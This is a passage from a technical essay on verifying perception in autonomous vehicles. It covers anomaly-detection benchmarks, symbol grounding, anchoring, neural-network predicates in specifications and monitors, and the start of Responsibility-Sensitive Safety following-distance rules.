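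SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark that Robin Chan and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests such methods on photographs of roads. An anomaly here is anything outside the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a common dataset of street scenes. One part of the benchmark has 100 test images with anomalies such as animals and unusual vehicles. When the threshold is set to catch 95% of anomalous pixels, the softmax baseline also flags about 72% of ordinary ones. By 2023, the best methods had reduced this to below 5%.

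That is a large improvement, but 5% of an image with 600,000 pixels is 30,000 pixels, or the area of almost 90 pedestrians at 50 metres. A per-pixel rate also gives more weight to large objects. A method can catch 95% of the anomalous pixels and miss every small anomaly, so the benchmark also counts whole objects.

New kinds of object are very rare in ordinary driving, unlike in photographs chosen for their anomalies. Suppose one frame in a million contains such an object, and a detector catches 95% of these frames but also flags one ordinary frame in a thousand. In a million frames, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and an average of 0.95 correct ones. At ten frames per second, that is one false alarm every 100 seconds on average. Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring several flagged frames in a row, but this delays the response to real cases.

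Such a detector might not have prevented the Tempe collision. The software labelled the woman "other" 5.2 seconds before the impact, which in effect marked her as unfamiliar, but it was designed to then treat her as stationary. The towed pickup may have looked normal in any single image. Its motion was unexpected, and software can measure that too, by comparing an object's predicted and actual positions. In the simplified example, these would differ by about 1.3 metres after half a second. A threshold on that difference needs no class labels, only a way to track the same object from one moment to the next.

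### Specifying a detector for the unforeseen

A critic might say that none of this helps formal verification, because a specification for the detector would have to read something like "for every x, if x shows an unforeseen kind of thing, flag x". No one can write a formula for "unforeseen kind of thing", and no one can list the kinds instead, since any kind on the list would have been foreseen. The semantic gap would then be worse than it is for "pedestrian", because engineers at least have examples of pedestrians.

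The reply is that a detector can measure unfamiliarity without any definition of the new kind. It needs only the familiar data D, a distance d and a threshold t:

flag(x) if and only if d(x, D) > t

The right side of this formula contains only computations on stored numbers, so a verifier can work with it as it does with "sorted". A museum guard who knows every exhibit can notice an extra one without knowing what it is.

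The reply is correct as far as it goes, but it changes the property. The formula defines being far from the data, and whether that matches being a new kind of thing depends on d. A pedestrian in a carnival costume may be far from every training image, while a delivery robot built like a small child may be close to many. To choose a distance that separates kinds as people do, engineers would again need the missing account of what belongs to each kind.

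The two errors also differ in what engineers can guarantee about them. Suppose engineers set aside 999 ordinary images not used in training, compute the distance for each, and make t the tenth largest. If the next ordinary image comes from the same source, its distance is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so the detector flags it with a probability of at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%. This holds for any network and any distance measure.

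No comparable guarantee exists for misses, which matter more for safety than false alarms do. Any useful detector leaves many images unflagged, and a new kind of object might produce only such images. Without some assumption about what new objects look like, nobody can put an upper limit below 100% on the share of them that the detector will miss.

Engineers can replace the guarantee with evidence. They can remove all cyclists from the training data, retrain the network and count how many cyclists the detector flags as unfamiliar. Repeating this for each class on the list gives an estimate of how often the detector will flag kinds of object that were not in its training data. Engineers who rely on this estimate assume that new kinds of object will stand out about as much as cyclists do among cars and pedestrians, but a pickup truck facing the wrong way might not.

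## Symbol grounding between perception and the verifier

Even if engineers agreed on a definition of "pedestrian", settled every borderline case and listed every kind of thing that will ever use a road, a verifier would still work with the symbol Ped. Its proofs would be about people only if something connected that symbol to them. Explaining this connection is what philosophers and cognitive scientists call the symbol grounding problem.

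### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks how the symbols in a formal system could have meanings of their own, rather than only the meanings that people give them when interpreting the system. He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each entry explains one string with other strings, so the learner only gets from one unexplained string to another. A person who already speaks another language might manage it by using that language and their knowledge of the world, as codebreakers do with ancient scripts. Harnad thinks that someone with no first language could not, and that a purely symbolic model of the mind is in the same position.

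His solution adds two kinds of representation that are not symbols. An iconic representation is a copy of the pattern an object produces on the senses, such as the shape a horse casts on the retina. Comparing these copies is enough to tell two horses apart. It is not enough to identify both as horses, because there are too many such shapes and they blend into those of mules and donkeys. A categorical representation keeps only the features that reliably distinguish horses from anything people could confuse with them. The name "horse" attaches to this second representation, and names can then combine:

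Zebra(x) ↔ Horse(x) ∧ Striped(x)

Someone who has learned to recognise horses and stripes could use this formula to identify the first zebra they ever see. Harnad suggested using neural networks to learn the features. A modular self-driving car has much the same design, with a network that turns pixels into labels and a planner that applies rules to the labels.

### Proofs that hold under any reading

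Proof assistants, which are programs that check mathematical proofs, are a clear case of symbols without a ground. Suppose an engineer gives one these two axioms:

Ped → Warn

Warn → Brake

The proof assistant confirms that Ped → Brake follows from the axioms. If Ped means "it is raining", Warn means "the rain sensor is wet" and Brake means "the wipers are on", the same proof shows that the wipers are on when it rains. A proof holds under every interpretation that makes its axioms true, so a machine can check it without any information about pedestrians or rain. A model checker also works without such information, since it treats Ped as a label on some of the states in a model.

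Adding axioms rules out some interpretations, but it never leaves just one as long as every predicate can be reinterpreted. Suppose the axioms are that pedestrians and vehicles are road users and that nothing is both a pedestrian and a vehicle. These stay true if "pedestrian" and "vehicle" swap meanings. A further axiom that every vehicle is heavier than every pedestrian blocks this swap, unless "heavier" also changes its meaning to "lighter". Engineers can tie Brake to a number in the car's software, but that doesn't fix the meaning of Ped. Ped → Brake is true if Ped means "a pedestrian is ahead" and the car brakes whenever one is, but it is also true if Ped means a condition that never occurs.

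Harnad notes that, strictly speaking, grounding is a problem for models of the mind and not for AI in general. An automated dictionary is useful even if it does not understand its symbols, because its users do. A verifier in an office is useful for the same reason, since engineers supply the intended meaning when they read the result. On the road, the perception function determines whether Ped is true at each step, with no engineer there to do it.

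A recent tool for checking operating conditions shows where the verifier's part ends. Rafie, Schindler and Rausch (2025), in *VeriODD*, start from a list of the conditions under which an automated driving system may operate. The tool translates this list, together with a description of the current situation, into formulas for Z3, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. In their parking example, the system needs a curve and a parking lot longer than 12 metres. It must not operate if there is a puddle or snow on the surface and the location is on the shoulder or partly in the car's lane. The description of the current situation reads:

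length = 13, curve = true, surface = snow_covered, location = on_shoulder

Z3 correctly reports that this situation violates the conditions, but it takes the description as a list of facts. If a camera system mistook the snow for dry concrete and wrote "dry", Z3 would report that the system may operate, and its logic would still be correct. Z3 handles "snow_covered" only as a string of letters. Rafie and colleagues ran 145 tests to check whether the translation produces the expected formulas and measured the running time for up to 5,000 situations. These tests suit a translator, but they don't check whether the description matches the actual ground conditions.

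### Legs, arms and a head

Definitions might seem to offer a way down from Ped to the pixels. Salay and Czarnecki write their sufficient condition for a pedestrian in an image I as a formula:

Ped1(I) ≡ Object(I) ∧ ∃ l, l′, t, a, a′, h ∈ I · Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ a ≠ a′

The symbol ∃ means "there are". The formula is true if the image contains two different legs, a torso, two different arms and a head, with the listed parts connected. It has two slips, both easy to correct. The list of connected parts omits the head, h, so the formula would be true even if the head were on the other side of the picture. The formula also doesn't require a standing posture, although the description in words does. Readers notice these slips because they know how heads are attached to people, but a proof assistant would accept either the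 original formula or a corrected one.

Salay and Czarnecki point out that the formula has a grounding problem, because it uses four other concepts to define one that nobody can specify. To apply it to an array of pixels, an engineer needs a formula for Leg. The engineer could define a leg as a thigh, a shin and a foot, suitably connected, but then "foot" needs a definition, and so on. If every definition uses further words for things in the world, the definitions either go on forever or return to a word already used, as in the Chinese dictionary.

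The series can also stop at a condition on pixels, but it is hard to find one that is true of legs and nothing else. With the camera from the earlier examples, a leg 0.8 metres long and 0.15 metres wide at a distance of 50 metres covers a strip about 16 pixels high and 3 wide. A program can check for "an upright strip of this size that is darker than its surroundings", but this condition is also true of a dark bollard of the same size, and false of a leg in pale trousers against a pale wall. Each improvement, such as "unless the strip belongs to a bollard", adds another word that has no formula, in this case "bollard".

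Harnad's zebra formula avoids the regress because the learner already recognises horses and stripes. An engineer could do the same by training one network to recognise legs, another to recognise heads and so on. The formula would then add knowledge about how bodies fit together, but its accuracy would depend on six separate recognitions. If each succeeds 98% of the time and the errors are independent, even a fully visible pedestrian would fail the condition about 11% of the time.

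### A language closer to the image

Salay and Czarnecki propose a specification language that suits pixels better than logic does, such as a deformable part model with its wire-frame layout of the body. They require any such specification to cover a large set of cases, have a formally defined meaning, allow automated inference, and let people understand the limits of the set it describes.

A deformable part model meets the first two requirements, and a program can at least compute its answer for any image. The fourth requirement is harder to meet. A person can read the model's layout, but each part is a template of learned weights. Even when a template resembles a head and shoulders, a person can't tell by looking at it which image patches will score above the threshold. Names such as "leg" are only captions that someone adds to the templates after training.

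The learned parts therefore bring the problem back on a smaller scale. The relations between the parts can be inspected, which improves on a network with no readable structure, but what counts as a part still depends on examples. Salay and Czarnecki accept this compromise because they find the model as a whole interpretable. An engineer could avoid learned parts by drawing the wire frame by hand and specifying the permitted lengths and angles. But the program would then need a rule for when a line in the frame matches the pixels, and the bollard would be a problem again.

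### Two claims at the interface

Whatever kind of detector is used, a proof about G(Ped → Brake) applies to the road only if two further claims hold. Stating them takes three pedestrian predicates, where the requirement has only Ped. The predicate Here is true when a pedestrian is ahead, Det is true when the detector reports one, and Ped is the symbol in the planner's software that the proof is about.

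1. The symbol is true whenever the detector fires: G(Det → Ped).
2. The detector fires whenever the thing is there: G(Here → Det).

Together with a proof of G(Ped → Brake), these give G(Here → Brake), which is the requirement people care about. The table shows what a single step can look like in a car that has the proof:

| Here | Det | Ped | Brake | Ped → Brake | Here → Brake | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
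| true | true | true | true | true | true | all links hold |
| true | true | false | false | true | false | claim 1 fails |
| true | false | false | false | true | false | claim 2 fails |
| false | true | true | true | true | true | false alarm |

Claim 1 can fail because software often filters a detector's reports. Suppose the planner sets Ped to true only after three reports in a row, to avoid braking for a brief false detection. If the detector finds a pedestrian in two frames, misses them in the third and repeats this pattern, Ped never becomes true, although the detector was right two thirds of the time. The car drives on, and G(Ped → Brake) holds throughout. Claim 1 can also fail if the detector has a separate label for wheelchair users and the planner isn't programmed to treat it as a kind of pedestrian.

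Det and Ped are variables in the car's software, so a verifier can find such failures of claim 1. It can't find failures of claim 2, because Here is not a variable. Proving claim 2 requires a model of how scenes with pedestrians produce pixels, or a formula that specifies which pixels show a pedestrian.

False alarms cause needless braking but do not make this requirement false. They can make a requirement false when the symbol is on the right of the arrow. Suppose the car may cross the centre line only to avoid a pedestrian, written G(Cross → Ped). If the detector mistakes a poster for a person and the car swerves into the opposite lane, the software satisfies the formula, but G(Cross → Here) is false on the road. This requirement needs the converse of both claims, that Ped is true only if the detector has fired and that the detector fires only if someone is there. A detector tuned to miss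 very few people will usually raise more false alarms, so it may suit the first requirement but not the second.

### Anchors

Roboticists have worked on part of this link for decades. Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2000), in *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*, define anchoring as linking each symbol to the sensor data about the object it names and preserving that link over time. They identify three basic functions, "find", "track" and "reacquire", and illustrate them with an unmanned aircraft that monitors traffic and a robot that finds its way around an office. For a car, "find" would mean matching the symbol ped-1 to a region of the image, "track" would mean following that region from frame to frame, and "reacquire" would mean recognising the same person when they reappear from behind a parked van.

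*Symbolic Learning and Reasoning with Noisy Data for Probabilistic Anchoring* (2020) sets out the formal parts. An anchor is a data structure that stores everything the robot has recorded about one object, under a name such as mug-1. A predicate grounding relation, g, links predicates to values of attributes that the robot can measure. *Semantic Relational Object Tracking* (2019) uses colour as its example, where g links a peak at a certain place in an object's colour histogram to a colour word. In simplified form, g might contain the entry

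(red, hue, 0° to 15°)

and "red" would then be true of any object with a hue in that range.

An engineer can write down and check this ground because hue is a number. No such attribute is available for "pedestrian", so the practical choice is to use a classifier's label as the measured value, as in (pedestrian, label, "person"). The entry is valid in the software, but the link between the symbol and the sensor data now depends entirely on the classifier. *Maintaining a Reliable World Model using Action-aware Perceptual Anchoring* (Liang, Choi and Kwok, 2021) describes a system with this structure. It applies rules to object detection results to keep track of things that have gone out of view, and it outperformed earlier systems at locating a hidden object in a set of 1,371 videos.

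Anchoring tracks individual objects better than it classifies them. Tracking is still valuable for safety. In Tempe, Uber's software discarded the woman's earlier positions whenever it changed her label. An anchor is tied to an object rather than to a label, so it would have kept those positions.

### What makes a detector's output about pedestrians

Philosophers have tried to explain how a state inside a brain or a machine can be about something outside it. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that most theories combine two ingredients, the first of which is causal. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, and certain neurons in the visual system carry information about edges because edges cause them to fire. Causation can't be the whole account, because a representation must be capable of error, and smoke can't misrepresent fire. If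 a detector fires for pedestrians and mannequins alike, a purely causal theory gives no reason to count the mannequin detections as errors, since the detector's output might mean "pedestrian or mannequin".

The second ingredient is a history of selection, which gives a state a function. Natural selection preserved the neurons because they responded to edges, so a neuron that fires without an edge is malfunctioning. Teleological theories explain content through such functions.

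A pedestrian detector seems to have both ingredients. Light from pedestrians causes its reports, and training kept the weights whose outputs agreed with people's labels. When it reports a mannequin as a pedestrian, it is wrong by the standard of those labels. But if the labellers had marked every mannequin as a pedestrian, the same theory would imply that its reports mean "pedestrian or mannequin". The theory explains where the standard comes from, but that standard may not be the one the engineer intended.

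### Vectors instead of symbols

Coelho Mollo and Millière developed their argument for large language models. These models compute with vectors, or lists of numbers, and in the basic case learn only from text. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how such vectors could be about anything outside language, and they call this the vector grounding problem. They distinguish five senses of "grounding" and hold that only referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents, solves the problem. Harnad's solution links symbols to sensory representations. They consider this insufficient because it does not explain how the sensory representations connect to the world.

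They illustrate this with a model that learns to predict recordings of everything that millions of people have seen, heard and done. Its words would have rich links to images and movements, but it would still have access only to recordings. In a Brains Blog post also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model that takes pixels as input still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns of pixels. They think language models can meet both conditions without cameras or bodies, because text carries traces of the world its writers live in, and further training for factual accuracy selects internal states that carry information about that world.

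Harnad disagreed in *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a post on his blog Skywritings. He holds that a word is directly grounded if the speaker can recognise and manipulate the things it refers to, and that about 1,000 such words are enough to define the rest of a dictionary, though definitions can't ground those words themselves. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but considers the problem unsolved. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, finds the picture of a word hooking onto an object too simple. Rhee argues that people judge what a speaker refers to by how the speaker distinguishes cases, accepts corrections and explains relations.

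Symbol grounding is easier to establish for a camera-based detector than for a language model, because the detector's input comes from the street and it is trained to match labels for what is there. It meets Coelho Mollo and Millière's two conditions fairly directly. It also has some of the recognition ability that Harnad requires, though he would want a robot to act on the world about as well as a person before he called its words meaningful.

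### Grounded and wrong

Even if everyone agreed that the detector's symbol is grounded, claim 2 would remain unproved. On the teleological account, a detector that misses one pedestrian in a thousand and one that misses one in five can represent the same thing, because both were selected using the same labels. Each misrepresents the scene when it misses someone, so a symbol can be grounded and still be false.

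Something can have a function without performing it reliably. The philosopher Ruth Millikan pointed out that the function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, although almost all sperm fail. Selection requires only enough successes, and a detector is selected on its training images, which may include no one in a carnival costume. Harnad's definition of categorical representations does require reliability, because their features must distinguish members of a category from anything that could be confused with them. But he describes a network as learning these features from the alternatives it has encountered so far and resolving the confusion only provisionally.

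Conversely, verification can work even if the symbols mean nothing to the machine. In a comment on the Brains Blog post, a reader objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. The objection is serious for the question of whether machines understand, but engineers still rely on thermometers. They compare the readings with a reference instrument at several temperatures, and because the liquid expands smoothly, they can infer the error at the temperatures in between. Engineers cannot make the same inference for pedestrian detectors, because a network's answers for sampled images may not predict its answers for the images in between, as in the braking study by Dreossi and colleagues.

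## Neural networks used as predicates in specifications

Engineers who have no formula for a stop sign can train a second network to recognise stop signs and put that network into the specification. Xie and colleagues call the second network a specification network and call their method neuro-symbolic verification. A specification network is no easier for people to interpret than the network under verification, but a verifier only needs its weights.

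### From a stop sign to a set of constraints

Let f be a network that takes a camera image and outputs "left", "right", "accelerate" or "decelerate". The specification network g takes the same image and answers "yes" if it detects a stop sign and "no" otherwise. The property to prove is:

if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate

Xie and colleagues write such properties in a language they call NESAL (Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language). A NESAL property has a condition on the inputs, a list of which network runs on which input, and a condition on the outputs:

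{x₁ = x₂}
y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(x₂)
{y₂ = yes → y₁ = decelerate}

The condition x₁ = x₂ gives both networks the same image. The last line compares only their outputs, so the property contains no formula that defines a stop sign in terms of pixels.

To check the property, a program writes out both networks as constraints, with a variable for each unit and the either-or rule for each ReLU. It then adds the negation of the last line, "y₂ = yes and y₁ is not decelerate", and a solver searches for values that satisfy everything at once. Here is a toy version with two pixels, p and q, whose values lie between 0 and 1:

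u = max(0, p + q − 1), and g answers "yes" if u > 0.5
v = max(0, p − 0.2), and f decelerates if v ≥ 0.4

A violation requires u > 0.5 and v < 0.4. The solver could return p = 0.55 and q = 1, which give u = 0.55 and v = 0.35, so g detects a stop sign and f does not decelerate. If f instead decelerates whenever v ≥ 0.3, the property holds for every image. In that case, u > 0.5 still implies p + q > 1.5, and since q is at most 1, p must be above 0.5 and v above 0.3.

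In general, f satisfies the property exactly when the negated condition is unsatisfiable, meaning that no values of the variables make all its parts true. (The paper's theorem has "satisfiable" here by mistake, but the background section has the correct term.) If the negated condition is satisfiable, the pixel values the solver finds are a counterexample.

The solver handles the constraints for f and g in the same way, so Xie and colleagues could build their tool on Marabou, an existing neural network verifier, without substantial changes to its core. But g makes verification harder because it adds ReLUs, each of which has two cases. Two networks with 51 hidden units in total have up to 2⁵¹ combinations of cases, or about 2 quadrillion. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but perception networks have far more than 51 units.

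### The 2,200 tasks

Xie and colleagues tried their tool on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and on ten of the 43 classes in a collection of German traffic signs. They shrank the traffic signs to 16 by 16 pixels, and no network had more than 105 hidden units. There were three kinds of property:

| Property | Tasks per dataset | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| If g recognises class c, f outputs c | 50 | counterexamples, one timeout | proved in every task |
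| If x resembles the training data and f outputs c, f is confident | 1,000 | counterexample in every task | counterexample in every task |
| f and g give nearly the same output scores | 50 | counterexample in every task | counterexample in every task |

Only 50 of the 2,200 tasks therefore ended in a proof. Xie and colleagues say there were many counterexamples because they had not trained the networks to satisfy any of these properties.

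In the confidence property, g is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it. Autoencoders usually reconstruct images poorly when they are unlike the training data, so the property applies only if the reconstruction is close to x. This makes the counterexamples more useful. Without the autoencoder, the verifier returned images of random noise, and Xie and colleagues found none that looked like the dataset. The two counterexamples they show with the autoencoder look much more like digits.

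They describe the confidence property as requiring a correct classification with high confidence, but the formula never compares f's prediction with a label. A network that confidently classifies every 3 as an 8 could therefore satisfy it.

### What the traffic-sign proofs show

All 50 traffic-sign tasks ended in a proof, which is surprising because the class property places no condition on the image and so also covers noise that neither network was trained on. Xie and colleagues believe that the low resolution is responsible. It may have helped, but g outputting "no" for every image could also explain the proofs. The property would then hold for any f, even one that never outputs c.

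This could easily happen because g was small in these tasks, with three layers of five hidden units. If all five units in one layer output 0 for every image, g's answer no longer depends on the image. Accuracy might not reveal the problem, because a g that always answered "no" would be right about 98% of the time if the 43 classes were equally common. Xie and colleagues report neither g's accuracy nor how often it answers "yes", so the proofs may show real agreement or may be trivially true.

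An engineer can use the solver to search for an image that g classifies as a stop sign. If none exists, the proof is worthless. Finding one isn't enough, since it might be noise, so the engineer should also run g on labelled images that weren't used to train either network. If g recognises 60 out of 100 stop signs, the proof guarantees that f decelerates for those 60 but doesn't constrain what f does for the other 40.

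### Predicates built from the network under test

Instead of training g on images, one can train it on values that f has already computed. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, the predicate "the road bends to the right" is a small classifier, called an input property characterizer, that takes as input the values of neurons close to f's output. People label the training images, and the classifier learns to predict the labels from these values. The verifier then has to analyze only the classifier and the last layers of f, which helps with networks that contain millions of neurons.

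The verifier also needs a specified set of possible neuron values. If it starts from all possible pixel values, it finds counterexamples that look nothing like a road, which experts reject. The method instead records the range of each neuron's values over the training images, and sometimes the range of differences between neighbouring neurons. The proof covers only values within these ranges, so the car needs a monitor that warns when a value falls outside them.

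The researchers applied this to a network from Audi that suggests where a car should drive next, using images from part of the A9 motorway in Germany. Under these assumptions, they could prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right, but not that it never suggests steering straight ahead there.

The proof also assumes that a classifier with a perfect score on the training images classifies all other images correctly. Without this assumption, the guarantee is only statistical, because the proof does not cover images in which the road bends to the right but the classifier fails to detect it. For some properties, no useful classifier was available. A classifier for traffic in the adjacent lanes did little better than chance, probably because f had discarded this information before its last layers. A predicate computed from those layers can express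 only the distinctions they preserve.

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) derive the predicate entirely from f. They record which neurons are active (have positive output) when f processes training images of a given digit. In one setting, the activation pattern for the digit 1 lists a neuron as "on" if it is active for at least 99% of the training images of a 1, lists it as "off" if it is active for at most 1%, and omits it otherwise. An image follows the pattern if every listed neuron is in its listed state when f processes the image.

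Geng and colleagues proved that one network assigns the label 1 to every image that follows the pattern for 1. This pattern covers 84% of the test images of a 1 (959 of 1,135). For the other digits, between 71% and 82% of the test images follow the digit's own pattern. Patterns cover far more unseen images than balls around training images can. In one example, a test image of a 1 was 0.53 away from the nearest training image, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the network misclassified that training image as an 8 after a change of only 0.2. A ball around the training image large enough to include the test image would therefore also include a misclassified image.

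Geng and colleagues suggest that the pattern can serve, to some extent, as a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. It more accurately defines what this network treats as a 1. The proof relates some of f's neurons to f's output, so if f had learned to treat a certain style of 7 as a 1, those images could follow the pattern too. A test image shown in the paper follows the verified pattern for 1 but is labeled 7. Geng and colleagues attribute such cases to the data, because the images are ambiguous even to people. That may be right, but only a person who looks at the image can tell, since the pattern is connected to digits only through f.

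### Concepts from captions

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, let engineers write predicates in ordinary words. They use CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. Like SAM 3, it matches words to images by comparing lists of numbers, in this case by their direction. The predicate "wheels > ears" is true of an image if its list is closer in direction to captions about wheels than to captions about ears. One can then require:

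if f(x) = truck, then wheels > ears

This checks whether f classifies an image as a truck for sensible reasons. Verifying CLIP together with f would take too much computation, so Mangal and colleagues fit a linear map from f's internal activations to CLIP's embeddings. The verifier then has to analyze only this map and the last layer of f. For a classifier with ten classes, the solver took at most a few seconds per property.

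The properties held only in small regions of f's internal values. For trucks and cars, three regions satisfied every property, but each contained only one valid input. Mangal and colleagues state that their proofs are sound only relative to the map's interpretation of words like "wheels".

One of their test images shows how this can go wrong. CLIP recognises the plane in the image, but f calls it a ship. Applying CLIP's classifier to f's internal values, after the map has converted them, also gives "ship". The map has carried f's mistake into the predicate that was supposed to check f.

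### Detectors and scene graphs

Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2023), in *Deeper Notions of Correctness in Image-Based DNNs*, use networks to find the part of an image to which a requirement applies. For example, one network marks the pixels that show hair, and the property is that recolouring those pixels must not change the output of the network being tested. They tested a network that predicts a person's gender from a photograph of their face. Of 8,417 photographs, 437 (5.2%) produced a violation when the skin tone was changed, and 502 (6.0%) when the hair colour was changed. Marking the regions by hand would have taken about 500 person-days, whereas the program generated the properties for all the photographs in under half an hour.

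Toledo and colleagues searched for violations and did not try to prove that there were none. They point out that the marking network's mistakes lead to false alarms in a search, but would result in a false guarantee if a verifier reported success. For example, if the network marks only half of someone's hair, the proof covers only changes to that half.

With the scene graphs that Woodlief proposes, an engineer could write a rule such as:

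if there is an n with label(n) = pedestrian, ahead(n) and distance(n) < 20, then Brake

People can read and correct this rule, which they can't do with an activation pattern. But for a proof about all images, the constraints would have to include the networks that produce the graph, as Xie and colleagues' constraints include g.

### Distance from reference images

Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, let engineers specify a concept by choosing reference images. An encoder, which is a network that maps similar images to nearby lists of numbers (embeddings), turns each reference image into a target. It does the same with the current camera image, giving z. The predicate is true if z is close enough to the nearest target:

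min d(z, t) ≤ ε, taken over all targets t

Embedding Temporal Logic combines these predicates with temporal operators such as G ("always"). In one example, the reference images show an object that a robot has not grasped, and the requirement is that the object remains ungrasped. At four successive steps, the distance to the nearest reference image is 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and the threshold ε is 0.409. The predicate is true for the first three steps and false at the fourth, when the robot grasps the object, so the monitor raises an alert. The logic is for monitoring a robot while it runs and does not prove anything about a network.

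The monitor's reports depend on the threshold ε, which Kapoor and colleagues set in two ways, both using runs with known correct answers. One is to choose the ε with the highest F1 score on these runs. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of the monitor's reports that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases that it reports.

The other way favours recall. For each of n runs, they find the largest distance at any step where the concept really applies. They sort these n distances and use the k-th smallest as ε, where

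k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

With 40 runs and α = 0.1, this is the 37th smallest. If a new run comes from the same source as the others, the monitor has at least a 90% chance of detecting every true step in it. This guarantee against misses is possible because the concept has labelled examples, which unforeseen objects do not have. The guarantee does not limit false alarms.

These are the F1 scores with the threshold chosen for F1, next to the best competing method where the paper tested one:

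| Task | F1 | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car reaches a goal | 0.85 | – |
| Simulated car enters a zone it should avoid | 0.80 | – |
| Simulated robot stacks blocks | 0.897 | 0.852 |
| Simulated robot sorts blocks | 0.593 | 0.585 |
| Simulated robot picks up and places an object | 0.961 | 0.992 |
| Real robot, average of five tasks with several phases | 0.813 | 0.390 |
| Real robot is holding an object | 0.666 | – |
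| Real robot has released an object | 0.258 | – |

The low score of 0.390 comes from Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model from 2024, so it is weak evidence of how current models would do. Even this model scored higher on one of the five tasks, 0.585 to 0.531.

In 98.6% of frames, the monitor was correct about whether the simulated car was at its goal. Its precision of 0.87 and recall of 0.83 imply that the car was at the goal in only about 5% of frames, so a monitor that never reported the goal would have been correct in about 95% of them. The threshold that favours recall raised recall to 0.93 and lowered precision to 0.79.

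Kapoor and colleagues also checked whether the monitor got the order of events right. It did in every run with the simulated car, in all 24 runs of the pick-and-place task and in four of the five tasks with several phases. It also reported "holding, then released" correctly in all 15 test episodes behind the last two rows of the table. However, the "released" predicate had a recall of 1, a precision of 0.162 and an agreement of 16.3%, as one would expect if it were true in nearly every frame. Kapoor and colleagues explain that an open gripper looks much the same before it grasps an object as after it lets go. With such a predicate, "holding, then released" becomes true almost as soon as the monitor detects holding. Since all 15 episodes did contain a release, the perfect score is very little evidence that the monitor can detect the order of events.

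### When both networks make the same mistake

The central objection to using networks as predicates is that a proof then shows only that learned functions agree, and they may agree on a mistake. Suppose snow covers half of a stop sign. If f drives on and g answers "no", the car has satisfied the property. The risk depends partly on how much the predicate has in common with f:

| Predicate | What it shares with f |
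|---|---|
| Specification network, object detector or scene graph | possibly training data and labelling rules |
| Input property characterizer | all layers except the last few |
| CLIP concepts read through the linear map | all layers except the last |
| Activation pattern | the neurons of f itself |

If the early layers of f lose the difference between a snow-covered stop sign and a snow-covered bush, a predicate that reads the later layers can't recover it. The plane that both f and the mapped predicate classified as a ship may be an example. A separate specification network might still detect the stop sign.

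If the proof succeeds, g misses every stop sign for which f fails to decelerate, because any such sign that g recognised would be a counterexample. On any set of images, f therefore misses no more stop signs than g. This makes the proof more useful than the objection suggests. If g recognises 9,990 of 10,000 stop signs in a test, f decelerates for at least those 9,990. Running f on the same images would also show this, but the proof applies to any later test of g as well, and a single well-tested g can be used to verify many versions of f.

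Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture. Suppose f and g each miss 200 of 10,000 stop signs. If their errors are independent, g also misses about 2% of the 200 signs that f misses, or 4, and a search could find the other 196 as counterexamples. If the same images are hard for both, they might miss the same 200. Full independence is unlikely. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported that 27 versions of a program, which students had written independently from one specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Two networks trained on separate collections of street photographs may both have seen few signs in snow, and both sets of labels may leave out wheelchair users.

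Training f and g on different data therefore makes a search for errors more productive, but it doesn't strengthen a completed proof. Once the property is proved, g also misses everything that f still misses, however the two networks were trained.

Xie and colleagues also suggest that a regulator, or a testing body such as Germany's TÜV, could supply g as a reference network. This would stop manufacturers from choosing a g that rarely outputs "yes" and give everyone the same rule for doubtful cases. The regulator can decide whether someone riding a kick scooter counts as a pedestrian, but approving g doesn't correct its failures to detect people in the road. Every approved car could then miss the same people, particularly if manufacturers trained f to imitate g. The regulator, too, would have to test g on labelled images. For now, g would also have to be small enough for a verifier to handle,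 which limits how accurate it can be.

The most convincing reply is that counterexamples are useful even if g is unreliable. When g outputs "yes" and f does not decelerate, a person can look at the image and decide which network is wrong. The 437 and 502 violations that Toledo and colleagues found are useful in this way, as long as someone checks that the program recoloured the right pixels. This supports using networks as predicates to search for errors, but not to prove properties. A search for disagreements can't find a stop sign that both networks miss, so engineers still need people to label recorded drives.

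## Verified motion planners that assume correct perception

Engineers can also leave the perception function out of the proof. They take the positions and speeds of other road users as given, and prove that the planner never causes a collision. Several groups have completed such proofs, some with a computer checking every step. The proofs differ in how much perception error they allow for.

### A safe following distance

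*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* proposes a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which is meant to ensure that a self-driving car never causes an accident. The rules can't ensure that the car is never in one, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing if the cars beside it steer into it.

The simplest rule concerns a car that follows another in the same lane. In the worst case that RSS considers, the lead car suddenly brakes at b_lead, the hardest braking that the rule allows for. The car behind has a response time ρ, during which it may even accelerate, at up to a. It then brakes at b_own or harder until it stops. If its speed is v and the lead car's speed is u, the distances are:

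- car behind, during the response time: vρ + ½aρ²
- car behind, while braking from its new speed v + aρ: (v + aρ)² / (2·b_own)
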